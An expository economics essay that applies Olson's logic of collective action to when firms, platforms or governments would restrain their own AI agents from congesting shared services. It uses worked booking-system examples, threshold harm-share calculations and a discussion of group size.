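# When a large principal will restrain its own AI agents: group size, privileged groups and internalized harm

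## Why a small user gains from an aggressive agent, and when a large one does not

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as booking, buying, negotiating and downloading for a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal also chooses the agent's configuration, meaning its model, instructions and limits, which affects how hard the agent can push for the principal's interests. An aggressive agent serves its principal even when this harms others more than it benefits the principal, while a cooperative agent forgoes such gains.

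The choice matters to outsiders because agents with different principals use the same services and markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching and contracting cheaper but also to cause congestion. Crawlers competing to download training data for language models have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline, as Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

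Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why harm like this persists even when everyone involved dislikes it. It also explains the exception, in which a party large enough to suffer much of the damage it causes may hold back for its own sake.

### A hundred assistants on one service

Suppose 100 AI assistants share a service that slows down as requests pile up, such as a booking system. If one assistant becomes aggressive and floods the system with requests, its principal gains 3 units, which could be money or minutes saved. The extra load also does 10 units of damage, spread evenly across all 100 assistants, so each loses 0.1, including the aggressive one. At the start, each assistant has a different principal, all the assistants are cooperative, and every principal's position is 0.

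A principal that switched would gain 3 and bear 0.1 of the damage itself, for a net gain of 2.9. The remaining 9.9 of damage is external harm, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who chose to cause it. The other 99 principals' choices don't affect this comparison, because the damage from their assistants reaches the principal whether or not it switches.

| Other assistants that are aggressive | Principal's result if it holds back | Principal's result if it goes aggressive |
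|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 29 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 50 | −5 | −2.1 |
| 99 | −9.9 | −7 |

Going aggressive beats holding back by 2.9 in every row, so it is what economists call a dominant choice, one that is best for the chooser whatever the others do. All 100 principals therefore take it, and each ends with 3 − 100 × 0.1 = −7. If they had all held back, each would have stayed at 0.

While fewer than 30 assistants are aggressive, their principals do better than they would under universal restraint, and the principals of cooperative assistants do worse. At 30, the principals of aggressive assistants break even. Beyond 30, everyone is worse off than under universal restraint, but no principal gains by switching back alone. When all the assistants are aggressive, each principal gets −7, but one that foresees this and holds back alone gets −9.9.

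*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents that compete for a scarce resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they have. A principal with one assistant doesn't need this information, because its best choice would be the same with 50 rivals or 5,000, but a principal with many assistants does, because its own size affects which choice is best.

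### Olson's argument and his three kinds of group

A booking system that stays fast is what Olson called a collective good: if one member of the group enjoys it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. It fits his definition even though capacity gets used up, because the definition does not require one member's use to leave as much for the others. Members keep the system fast by refraining rather than by paying in. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity calls these constraint cases and traces a sharp statement of them to Vilfredo Pareto in 1916. Pareto observed that when everyone but one person refrains from some act, the community loses very little, while that person gains far more than his own part of the loss. In the booking system, his gain is 3 and his part of the loss is 0.1.

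Olson argued against a belief common in the social sciences of his day, that people with a common interest will act on it much as one person acts on his own. He thought this belief contradicted self-interest. His central analogy is a competitive market. Every firm would like a high price, but each gains by selling another unit as long as the price exceeds the cost of making it. All of them expand, the price falls, and if buyers respond only weakly, the industry's total revenue falls too. A firm that foresees this and cuts its own output does even worse, because the price drops anyway and it has less to sell. The lone restrained principal at −9.9 is in the same position.

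Olson argued that in a large group no one notices a single lapse or changes plans because of it, so a member has no reason to keep contributing for fear that others would stop if he did. He also argued that loyalty or ideology would not solve the problem, using the hardest case he could find, the national state. It has patriotism, a shared culture and the indispensability of law and order behind it, yet he pointed out that no major modern state had managed to live on voluntary contributions, and that all of them tax.

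Olson said that his argument does not fully apply to small groups, though "small" is slightly misleading, because what matters is how much of the group's gain goes to any one member. If one member's share is worth more than the full cost of producing the gain, that member will pay the cost alone. The same 100 assistants can therefore form any of Olson's three kinds of group, depending on how many principals they work for.

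Suppose one firm runs 60 of the assistants and 40 individuals run one each. The firm still gains 3 from one more aggressive assistant but now loses 6, because 60 of the 100 shares of damage fall on its own assistants. It therefore keeps all 60 cooperative without needing anyone's agreement. This is a privileged group, which Olson defines as one where each member, or at least one, gains from securing the collective good "even if he has to bear the full burden of providing it himself".

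The term "privileged group" makes the firm's position sound better than it is. Going aggressive is still the dominant choice for each of the 40 individuals, and they take it, so the group gets less of the good than would be best for it. Each individual ends at −1 (3 minus 40 times 0.1), while the firm, which caused none of the damage, loses 4 on every assistant it runs. Olson described a systematic tendency in such groups toward the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. The firm would still do worse by going aggressive in retaliation, since it would then lose 7 on every assistant. Olson added in a footnote that even a privileged group may fail if its members fall out while bargaining, or if several of them would each find it worthwhile to act alone but each waits for another. He doubted that they would keep making that mistake forever.

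If instead ten firms run ten assistants each, an extra aggressive assistant brings its owner a gain of 3 and a loss of only 1, so no firm will hold back just to spare itself that loss. But a firm that makes all ten of its assistants aggressive inflicts a loss of 10 on each of the other nine firms, which are likely to notice and may retaliate. Each firm therefore has to consider how the others will react, as the few sellers in a concentrated market do. Olson called this an intermediate group and held that its members may or may not obtain the collective good, but never will without some coordination or organisation.

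The original 100 principals with one assistant each are, more or less, a latent group, in which no member's conduct affects any other member enough to provoke a response. A switch harms each of the others by 0.1, and few people would trace such a slight delay to a particular stranger's assistant. Olson concluded that only a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on what each member did, will get such a group to act.

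The border between intermediate and latent groups is less fixed than the definitions suggest. Olson defined noticeability by the information and institutions a group actually has, so a booking system that published every assistant's request count could turn a latent group into an intermediate one. Whether a group is privileged depends on its largest member's own gains and losses, which better information about the other members does not change.

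### Models in which every principal is tiny

Recent work on how people choose their agents mostly assumes the latent case. Willis and colleagues simulate 512 users, each with one assistant, who copy the setups of peers with higher payoffs, and selfish setups take over in larger groups. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, concludes that voluntary restraint does not protect a shared resource, because unscrupulous counterparties quickly out-extract an organisation that configures its agents to respect it. The study does not limit this conclusion to organisations of a particular size. It is surely right for an organisation with a small part of the traffic, but the firm with 60 assistants still gains by holding back, even though the 40 individuals out-extract it.

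*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) takes the assumption to its limit by modelling a continuum of infinitely many users, each with zero weight. Users are paired at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both do well if both cooperate but each does better still by defecting. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Before playing, each user picks either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can cooperate or defect. Each player sees which AI the other has picked.

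Some users are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who place an extra value on mutual cooperation (3 in the illustration) and are willing to cooperate if they think the other side probably will. Nobody can tell the two types apart, so without AI, conditional cooperators must make up at least half of the population for any cooperation to start. The moral AI lowers that threshold to one sixth, because others can see that its user has given up the option to defect, so they don't need to trust that user. If 40 percent of the population are conditional cooperators, seven in ten of them adopt the moral AI under Ao and Wu's formula, and the other three cooperate whenever they meet someone who has adopted it.

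Selfish users never adopt the moral AI. They too can see who has given up the option to defect, and at that 40 percent mark they earn about 2.1 on average, compared with 1.3 for the conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu then let the type that earns more become more common over time. The conditional cooperators fall toward one sixth of the population, and demand for the moral AI goes to zero. The researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour unconstrained AIs because they can behave well when that is useful without giving up anything else. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion for nearly the opposite reason. In their model, the constraint makes the moral AI worth having, but its success reduces the share of users who want it.

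The result holds when some assumptions are relaxed. If players only sometimes see which AI the other side has, users abandon the moral AI sooner and the erosion stops earlier. If the constraint occasionally fails, the moral AI keeps its users for longer and the erosion goes further. But the result can change if players may refuse an opponent. In one equilibrium, everybody, including selfish users, adopts the moral AI and refuses to play anyone who has not, so neither type has an advantage. Equilibria with erosion are also possible, and the model does not determine which will occur.

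In all of the variations, each user is a negligible share of the population. If one company ran a third of the agents, a third of the opponents its agents met would be its own. Each time two of its aggressive agents met, they would earn it a total of 2, where two cooperative agents would have earned it 6. This loss cannot occur in a continuum, because a user never meets her own agent. Treating users as negligibly small seems reasonable for people picking a personal assistant, but much less so for a platform or ministry that deploys thousands of agents. Results do change when decision-makers are larger. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models a shared resource in which each decision-maker acts for a whole population. The resource gets worse as the number of populations grows, but in some regions of the model it never runs out.

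### What to ask about a given principal

Without the assumption that a principal is small, whether a particular firm, platform or government would gain by restraining its agents, even if nobody else did, depends on how much of the harm they cause comes back to it. A principal internalizes harm when it bears the harm itself and so counts it when choosing. A principal with one of the 100 assistants internalizes 0.1 of every 10 in harm, against a gain of 3, so it will not restrain its assistant, while a principal with all 100 internalizes the full 10 for the same gain and will restrain them.

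Predicting whether a principal of intermediate size will restrain its agents takes several steps. The first is to calculate the harm share above which restraint benefits the principal, where the harm share is the fraction of the total harm that falls on the principal who causes it. The second is to find out who chooses the agents' configuration, because a company that sells 60 assistants to 60 customers who set them up as they like is not one principal with 60 assistants. The third is to measure how much of the harm returns to that chooser, which can be more or less than its share of the agents. The prediction also has to account for smaller principals, who may use up the capacity that a large one frees, and for whether each additional aggressive agent adds the same amount of harm, as the booking example assumes. Only then is it definite enough to compare with experiments on language-model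 agents and evidence from actual markets. If no principal would benefit from restraint, the group needs some other remedy.

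## Calculating when restraint pays for a single principal

### The threshold share

When a principal makes one more of its agents aggressive, it receives a private gain, g, before counting any harm. The switch also does a total harm, H, to everyone together, including the principal. The principal's harm share, s, is the fraction of H that it bears, so the switch is worth g − sH to it. Restraint pays when this value is negative, which happens when s is greater than g/H, the threshold share.

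In the booking system, g is 3 and H is 10, so the threshold share is 30 percent. A principal that bears more than 30 percent of the damage its assistants do will restrain them even if nobody else does, and one that bears less will not. This holds as long as each aggressive agent adds the same amount of harm, however many there already are.

The group bears all of the harm, so the switch is worth g − H to the group, and restraint is better for it whenever H exceeds g, no matter who owns the agent. The principal counts only sH, so it makes the wrong choice for the group whenever the gain lies between sH and H. For an individual with one of the 100 assistants, that range runs from 0.1 to 10, which covers nearly every case where restraint would benefit the group. For a firm with 40 of them, it runs from 4 to 10. The firm will pass up a trick that gains it 3 but will use one that gains it 5, even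 though either trick does 10 in total harm. A group can therefore be privileged for one kind of aggression and not for another.

The same arithmetic applies when the harm is a failure to contribute to a shared good. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a game in which ten agents can each contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a shared pool. The pool grows fivefold and is split equally among them. An agent that keeps a token gains 1 and deprives the group of 5, so the threshold share is 1/5. A principal with one agent would get back only half of each token it contributed, so it would keep them all. With two agents it would break even, and with three it would get back 1.5 tokens for each one it contributed. If a principal with three agents contributed all 60 of their tokens and the other seven agents contributed nothing, the pool would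 grow to 300 and give each agent 30. The principal's agents would end up with 30 each, against 20 if nobody contributed, while the seven free riders would end up with 50 each.

In games of this type, the multiplier alone determines what share of the group a principal must control to gain from contributing on its own. Willis and colleagues gave their agents a public goods game in which the pool doubles, so a principal would need more than half of the group, or three agents in their groups of 4 and 33 in their groups of 64.

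### Unequal principals on the booking system

Suppose now that one large firm runs 40 of the 100 assistants, a mid-sized firm runs 20, and 40 individuals run one each.

| Principal | Harm share | Value to it of one more aggressive assistant | Choice | Result per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm (40) | 40% | 3 − 4 = −1 | Holds back | −6 |
| Mid-sized firm (20) | 20% | 3 − 2 = 1 | Goes aggressive | −3 |
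| Each individual (1) | 1% | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 | Goes aggressive | −3 |

Only the large firm is above the threshold. The other 60 assistants stay aggressive and do 60 × 0.1 = 6 units of damage to every assistant on the system. The large firm's assistants gain nothing and end at −6, while the others each gain 3 and end at −3. Both results are better than the −7 that every assistant would get if all 100 were aggressive. In total, the large firm gives up 120 units and prevents 400 units of damage, 160 of which would have fallen on its own assistants, for a net gain of 40. The owners of the other 60 assistants avoid 240 units of damage and give up nothing.

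Holding back is now the large firm's dominant choice. If nobody else is aggressive, it gets 0 per assistant by holding back and −1 by going aggressive. If all 60 of the others are aggressive, it gets −6 by holding back and −7 by going aggressive. The difference is always 1 in favour of holding back. For an individual, going aggressive still beats holding back by 2.9, because the large firm's restraint changes neither the individual's gain from going aggressive nor the small share of the resulting damage that the individual bears.

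A game like this is still a free rider problem, but it is no longer a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as requiring every party to prefer defecting whatever the others do. Cullity uses policing as an example in the Encyclopedia. Someone may have an incentive not to pay for a police force that millions of people support, but if there were no police, they might well join a local vigilante group, because in a small group their own contribution would make them noticeably safer.

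Mergers can create a principal of this kind. Suppose the large firm began as two firms with 20 assistants each. Each firm bore 20 percent of the damage it did, so one more aggressive assistant was worth 3 − 2 = 1 to its owner, and all 100 assistants on the system were aggressive. The merger adds no assistants and doesn't change the booking system. But the merged firm also bears the 2 units of damage that each aggressive assistant used to do to the other firm. One more aggressive assistant is now worth 3 − 4 = −1 to its owner, so the merged firm restrains all 40.

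The two firms could have agreed to hold back without merging, and each would have ended with a total of −120 instead of −140. But each would have had an incentive to break the agreement, because a firm that broke it while the other kept it would have ended at −100 and left its partner at −160. Merging removes this incentive because the merged firm has no partner to cheat.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, approached the same threshold by asking how many people must hold back together before they gain from it, while everyone else carries on as before. He called this number k. In the booking system k is 31, because thirty restrained assistants spare one another exactly the 3 units that each gives up, and with a thirty-first they come out ahead. Schelling pointed out that a player who affects others twice as much as an ordinary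 player, and whom others affect twice as much, is equivalent to a coalition of two. By that reasoning the large firm is a coalition of 40 that no member can leave. Both halves of his condition matter, because a firm whose assistants did plenty of damage but suffered little of it would have a harm share well below its share of the assistants.

### Olson's condition

Olson came to the same condition by asking when one member of a group would pay for a collective good alone. Leaving off his subscripts, let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to the member, and C the total cost. The member gains by paying the whole cost if FV > C, or equivalently F > C/V. In the booking system, the good is the damage avoided, so V corresponds to H, C to the gain given up, g, and F to the harm share, s. The condition then becomes s > g/H.

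He also applied it to firms in a market, where the "good" is a high price. If production costs nothing, as he assumed for simplicity, g is the price of one more unit and H is what all the sellers lose because that unit pushes the price down. The size of that price drop depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A firm should stop expanding when its market share equals the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1/4, for example, cutting output by 1 percent raises the price by 4 percent, and a firm should stop expanding when it has a quarter of the market. With a thousand equal firms, the elasticity would have to be 1/1000 or less before any of them held back.

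In the market case, H counts only the harm to sellers. When the price falls, buyers gain what sellers lose on the units they were already selling. A large seller that restrains its pricing agents to avoid its share of that harm therefore does so at its customers' expense. Olson noted that competition between a few large firms and many small ones can seriously misallocate resources. The formula still predicts that the principal will hold back, but anyone using it to judge whether that restraint is good for society must first decide whose losses H includes.

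Olson stated his condition in terms of total cost because he expected collective goods to be expensive to start. The first unit might require new equipment or an organisation, and later units would cost less. So a member has to ask whether any amount of the good is worth its full cost, as well as how much to provide. For AI agents, the starting cost might be building limits into the agents and checking that they keep to them. Restraining each assistant saves the large firm 4 units and costs it 3, which leaves it 40 units ahead in total before the starting cost. If the limits cost more than 40 to build and check, the firm won't restrain its assistants.

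In Olson's model, a member keeps adding to the amount of the good, T, until F × dV/dT = dC/dT, where its fraction F of the group's gain from a little more of the good equals the cost of that extra amount. The best amount for the group is where dV/dT = dC/dT. Suppose acting aggressively is worth 3 to the large firm for each of the 20 assistants that handle routine bookings and 6 for each of the 20 that handle urgent ones. The firm bears 4 of the damage from each aggressive assistant, so it restrains the routine assistants and lets the urgent ones act aggressively. Each urgent one nets the firm 2 but does 6 of damage to everyone else, so the group would be better off if all 40 held back.

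In Olson's account, the other members do not make up the shortfall by each providing the good in proportion to its own fraction. Once the member with the largest fraction has as much as it is willing to pay for, the others get that amount free. That is already more than they would have bought for themselves, so they buy nothing. The largest fraction in the group therefore determines how much is provided, and the smaller that fraction is, the larger the shortfall.

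Restraint is harder to supply than most of the goods Olson had in mind. A rich landowner can pay for an entire lobbying campaign against a property tax, but the large firm can hold back only its own 40 assistants. Even if the damage to the system hurt the firm so much that it wanted all 100 assistants restrained, the other 60 would remain aggressive unless it paid or pressed their owners to restrain them. The mid-sized firm would also contribute by holding back any of its assistants whose aggression would gain it less than 2.

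Olson found that voluntary, independent action produces the best amount only if members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as they share its benefits. In the booking system, the other principals would have to cover 60 percent of whatever the large firm gives up. The firm would then lose 2.4 instead of 6 by holding back an urgent assistant and save 4, so it would restrain urgent assistants too. Olson gave the example of a tenant farmer who keeps half the crop but pays for all the fertiliser. The tenant will stop buying fertiliser when another dollar's worth adds less than two dollars to the harvest, although the farm as a whole would profit from using more. Olson argued that no way of splitting the cost leads a voluntary group to provide too much, because anyone who pays a larger share of the cost than he receives of the benefit will stop too soon.

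This is the mechanism behind the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Olson thought it could help explain why large countries seem to bear a disproportionate share of the burden in NATO and the United Nations. In a footnote he added that the largest member may not end up paying for everything, because a member that has already given up a lot values its remaining income more, while the others, who have been getting the good for free, may want more of it.

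Olson doubted that bargaining would even out the burden. The large member can only threaten to provide less, and he argued that this threat isn't very believable because the large member enjoys the largest fraction of the good and so would suffer more than the small member it was threatening. This leaves out what the large member saves by no longer contributing. If the large firm made its assistants aggressive to punish the mid-sized firm, it would suffer 160 in extra damage but collect 120 in gains, for a net loss of 40. The mid-sized firm would lose 80, which it could avoid by restraining its own 20 assistants at a loss of only 20. A firm barely over the threshold would lose almost nothing by carrying out such a threat, so a rival of some size has reason to take it seriously. The 40 individuals don't, because none of them could call off the punishment by changing a single assistant.

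### Estimating the gain and the harm

A principal can usually estimate g with an A/B test, in which it makes a random half of its agents aggressive, leaves the rest cooperative and compares the results. The comparison should include running costs, since an agent that sends ten times as many requests may cost more to operate. Suppose the large firm runs this test with 20 assistants in each half. The extra load slows all 40 equally, so it drops out of the comparison, and the aggressive assistants gain an average of 3 more each than the cooperative ones. This difference is a correct estimate of g, but it isn't the benefit of making every assistant aggressive. A manager who treated it as that benefit would expect the firm to gain 120, when it would actually lose 40.

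Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that treating one unit changes the results of others. According to *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025), online platforms commonly want to know what would happen if they applied a change to everyone rather than to no one, and interference prevents an ordinary test from measuring this. The most common remedy is to group units that affect one another and switch each group as a block, which reduces the bias but makes the estimate less precise. If the booking system ran separately in each city, the large firm could make all its assistants aggressive in some cities and none in others. Comparing the cities would then give g − sH directly, here −1, and the firm would not need to know H.

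An outsider, such as a regulator trying to predict what the firm will do, usually can't run that experiment and has to estimate the parts. H is harder to estimate because most of the harm lands on people whose results the principal never sees. Researchers at Amazon and Stanford study a related problem in *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (2025), where the experimenter can randomise only some of the units while the rest still affect congestion and matching. A ride-sharing company, for instance, might try a new dispatch policy on some drivers and measure the effect on riders, many of whom also deal with drivers outside the trial. The researchers model how each outcome changes with its exposure to the treatment. On the booking system, this would mean varying how many assistants are aggressive and relating every user's delay to the number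 active at that moment. The operator has the records to do this, but a firm that is one of its customers probably doesn't.

Interference can also distort g when the harm is uneven. If aggressive assistants jump the queue, the cooperative ones bear most of the delay, so the gap between the two halves of the test includes harm to the cooperative half as well as the gain to the aggressive half. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), on experiments in online marketplaces, cites earlier work that found interference bias of up to 230 percent of the effect being measured. An upward error of that size would turn a g of 3 into 9.9 and make the threshold look like 99 percent. The accepted solution is to keep the two groups completely apart, but the paper finds that isolation has a measurable downside on the supply side of the market.

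Such errors matter more the closer the principal is to the threshold. With g estimated at 3 and H at 10, the verdict on each principal would be wrong under the following conditions.

| Principal | Harm share | Verdict is wrong if g is really | Or if H is really |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 40% | above 4 | below 7.5 |
| Mid-sized firm | 20% | below 2 | above 15 |
| Individual | 1% | below 0.1 | above 300 |

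So a modest error can reverse the prediction for either firm, but almost no plausible error would change the prediction that an individual won't hold back. Underestimating g or overestimating H makes the threshold look too low, so the calculation predicts restraint from some principals that won't provide it. The opposite errors make it predict no restraint from some principals that would restrain their agents. If both estimates are too high or too low by the same percentage, the errors cancel.

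Leaving out harm to outsiders need not affect the prediction. Suppose the booking traffic also slows a payment service whose users have nothing to do with the 100 assistants, and each aggressive assistant does 10 units of harm there. Counting that harm raises H to 20 and lowers the threshold share to 15 percent. It also lowers the large firm's share of the harm from 40 percent to 20, because the firm bears none of the added harm. The firm still loses 4 against a gain of 3, so it holds back. Multiplying the new total by the old share would put the firm's loss at 8 and wrongly suggest that it would pass up gains of 5 or 6.

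## Identifying who chooses the agents and how large the group is

The threshold calculation treats the principal as a single party that gains from an aggressive agent, bears part of the harm and decides how the agent behaves. With most AI agents, several parties share that decision, and they gain and lose different amounts.

### Who can change the setting

| Party | What it usually controls |
|---|---|
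| End user | The task, the budget, the accounts the agent may use, and any preferences left open to users |
| Deploying firm | The agent's standing instructions, the choice of model, its tools, and limits on spending and requests |
| Platform that hosts the agents or receives their traffic | Who may connect, how many requests each account may send, and penalties for breaking its rules |
| Model developer | The model's training, including what it refuses to do, and the terms that customers must accept |
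| Government | Laws that bind all the others, and the configuration of its own departments' agents |

Users cannot undo a model's training, and they usually cannot lift a limit that the deploying firm has set. An assistant therefore floods the booking system only if someone wants it to and nobody with the power to stop it does so. Each party with that power has its own private gain and share of the harm, so the calculation has to be done separately for each party and for the setting that matters, which here is the limit on requests.

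If the firm with 40 assistants sets one limit for all of them, it is a single principal with a 40 percent harm share. If it lets 40 employees set their own limits and rewards each for the bookings they make, it behaves like 40 principals with one assistant each. An executive whose bonus depends on completed bookings, with no deduction for delays, may likewise allow flooding that loses the firm money. Shareholders may not prevent this, because in a large corporation they are what Olson called a latent group, in which each owns too little to gain from ousting managers who serve themselves. Predictions of the firm's conduct should therefore consider what the person who sets the limit is paid for.

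Governments can have the largest harm share, since a government acting for its citizens would count all the harm done inside its borders, no matter whose agents caused it. But Olson remarked that states often have interests and ambitions apart from those of their citizens. Governments can also set rules for agents they don't run. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act already requires monitoring of AI systems and, in certain contexts, human oversight.

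### Why a developer's market share overstates its harm share

Suppose one developer's model runs 40 of the 100 assistants, each for a different customer. The 4 units of damage that each aggressive assistant does to those 40 fall on the customers. The developer bears only the revenue it loses as a result, plus anything the law makes it pay. We therefore can't assign it the large firm's 40 percent harm share and predict on that basis that it will forbid flooding.

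Suppose a customer would pay the developer 0.5 more for an assistant that can flood the system, and the resulting delays lead the 40 customers together to spend 0.2 less. The developer gains 0.5 and loses 0.2, so it allows flooding. Its harm share is 0.2 out of 10, or 2 percent, and its threshold share is 0.5 out of 10, or 5 percent.

Market share would give the right prediction if the developer received the same share of the gains and losses. A developer that received a sixth of both would gain 0.5 and lose 0.67 from flooding, so it would forbid flooding, as would a firm that owned all 40 assistants. But the developer probably receives a larger share of the gains. A customer whose assistant gets a table knows immediately that the assistant helped, while a customer whose booking takes longer is likely to blame the booking system. Competition increases the difference, because a developer that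 forbids flooding while its rivals allow it may lose customers, and the revenue it keeps by allowing flooding is part of its gain.

Costs can push the other way. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing loses money on every extra request, and it may cap requests for that reason alone. An observer could easily mistake the cap for concern about the harm, but the developer would drop it if it began charging by the request.

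### Kolt's suggestion about very large platforms

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues that making each agent serve only its own user is too narrow a goal because it ignores harm to third parties. For instance, an agent told to run an online business might buy products with an egregious environmental impact. Kolt leaves open whose interests agents should serve instead, but he raises in a footnote the possibility that some platforms will be so large that acting in the best interests of all their users is equivalent to acting in the public interest. If so, a platform that served all its users faithfully would be close to an ideal large principal. However, Kolt is asking what agents ought to do, which is a different question from what a platform will choose.

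The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a platform hosts 95 of the 100 assistants and sets its limits for the benefit of all its users together. Each additional aggressive assistant does 10 units of damage, 9.5 of which fall on those users, so the platform would forbid any trick that gains a user less than 9.5. The public as a whole would forbid any trick that gains less than 10, so the two disagree only about gains between 9.5 and 10. Similar logic applies to a case Kolt mentions, in which one company's agents bargain for both the buyer and the seller. If the buyer's agent talks the price down by 5, the company's customers as a group gain nothing, and any time the agents spend haggling is a loss.

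This works only for harm that falls on users. In the earlier example, each aggressive booking assistant does 10 units of harm to the payment service. Even a platform that hosted all 100 assistants and acted faithfully for their users would permit a trick that gained a user 12, although it did 20 units of harm in total. The users of a platform with 95 percent of the assistants also do not necessarily bear 95 percent of the harm. If flooding mainly crowds out people who book by telephone, most of the harm falls on people the platform does not serve.

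Kolt supports his suggestion with a similar argument that the legal scholar Jack Balkin made about social media. But another paper by Balkin, *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), stresses the harm that social media companies do to outsiders. Data about users also reveals things about people who resemble or know them, and a company that experiments on its users' moods affects many other people too.

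A platform also has to want to act for its users. Balkin argues that social media companies have a perpetual conflict of interest with their users, because they pay for free services by collecting users' data and selling advertisers access to those users. He proposes that the law treat the companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that dominant platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention, but they doubt that this remedy is adequate and fear that it would encourage complacency about the platforms' power. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes Khan and Pozen's objection that the duties could work only by undercutting what directors owe to shareholders, undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both.

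Neither side in that dispute expects size alone to make a platform loyal to its users. As a platform grows, its users' interests come closer to the public's, but the platform doesn't necessarily share those interests any more than before. Predicting what it will do still requires estimating how much revenue it loses when its users are harmed.

### A tenfold larger group

Suppose the booking system grows from 100 assistants to 1,000 while the large firm keeps its 40. Whether the firm still restrains its own assistants depends on how the harm changes.

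| | 100 assistants | 1,000 assistants, total harm still 10 | 1,000 assistants, each still suffers 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm from one more aggressive assistant | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Firm's harm share | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Threshold share | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Harm to the firm | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Firm's gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Firm's choice | Holds back | Goes aggressive | Holds back |

If the operator added servers as the service grew, total harm would stay at 10, because the same flood of requests would delay each user a tenth as much. But if the harm were something like false reviews that every assistant reads, each assistant would still suffer 0.1, since another 900 readers don't reduce the harm to the first 100. The firm's share of the harm would then fall from 40 percent to 4 percent, but its loss from an aggressive assistant would stay the same, and so would its choice.

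Many real cases will lie in between. The firm has 40 assistants and gains 3 by making one more of them aggressive, so it holds back as long as doing so harms each of the others by more than 3/40, or 0.075. With 1,000 assistants in all, that means a total harm above 75.

### The dispute over Olson's size thesis

Olson's best-known conclusion was "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", because each member of a larger group gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, any small subset is less likely to gain enough to act, and organising everyone costs more. The first two reasons hold in the middle column, where growth divides a fixed total among more members. They fail where each assistant still suffers 0.1, because the value of the good to the whole group grows as fast as the firm's fraction of it shrinks.

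Olson called a good "exclusive" when its benefit is fixed in supply. A high price is an exclusive good for the firms in a market, because one firm's extra sales come at the expense of another's. He called a good "inclusive" when its benefit expands with the group, as with a tax cut won by lobbying. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, used Olson's framework and found that as the group grows, the amount provided falls if the good is exclusive but rises if it is inclusive.

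Chamberlin attributes the rise to an income effect. A member who receives some of an inclusive good free from others is better off, and spends part of that gain on the good. He therefore cuts his own contribution by less than he receives, so the total goes up as members join. Congestion, Chamberlin's term for sharing a fixed benefit among more members, works against this. Several others, including the economist Martin McGuire in the same year, objected that Olson's result depends on dividing the good among the members.

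Olson noted the exception in footnote 68, where he imagined a small group whose collective good costs so little that any one member would gain by paying for all of it. If millions of people then joined and the cost stayed the same, that member would still pay, so a very large group would have some of the good. He called the case "surely empirically trivial" and added that the group would get only a minute fraction of the best amount, since each newcomer raises that amount but gives the original provider no reason to supply more.

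The larger booking system shows why he was unimpressed. Each additional aggressive assistant there lowers the result of each of the 1,000 assistants by 0.1. When the other 960 are all aggressive, the firm ends at −96 per assistant if it holds back and −97 if it joins in. Holding back is still better for the firm, but everyone would be at 0 if all the principals held back. In the original system, with the other 60 assistants aggressive, holding back improved the firm's result from −7 to −6. The firm gains 1 per assistant in both cases, but that gain is a seventh of its loss from joining in when the group is small and about a hundredth when it is large.

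Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that the exception is common. In their view, it depends on "jointness of supply", the extent to which a good costs the same however many people enjoy it. Their example of a good without jointness is a computer terminal that a professor buys for her whole department. A $500 terminal improves her own access by a tenth in a department of 10 but by a hundredth in a department of 100, so the purchase is worthwhile to her only if she values full access at more than $5,000 in the first and $50,000 in the second. They could find few goods without jointness that were also impossible to withhold from others, and had to invent a university rule to make the example work. Lobbying costs roughly the same whether it benefits one company or a thousand. Olson conceded in another footnote that most of the goods he studied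 had a large measure of jointness, which makes it harder to dismiss the exception as trivial.

Where jointness is high, Oliver and Marwell think a larger group has an advantage because it is more likely to include someone unusually willing and able to pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred would pay the whole fee to connect a site to an international network. About 10 percent of sites with 10 users would then be connected, about 60 percent of sites with 100, and virtually all sites with 1,000. They also calculated how many people it would take to buy a $125 software package if the average user would give $5. If everyone would give the same amount, it takes 25 people at a site of any size. If contributions are moderately skewed, it takes 15 people at a site with 100 users, 9 at a site with 1,000, and 7 at a site with 10,000. They call these contributors the critical mass.

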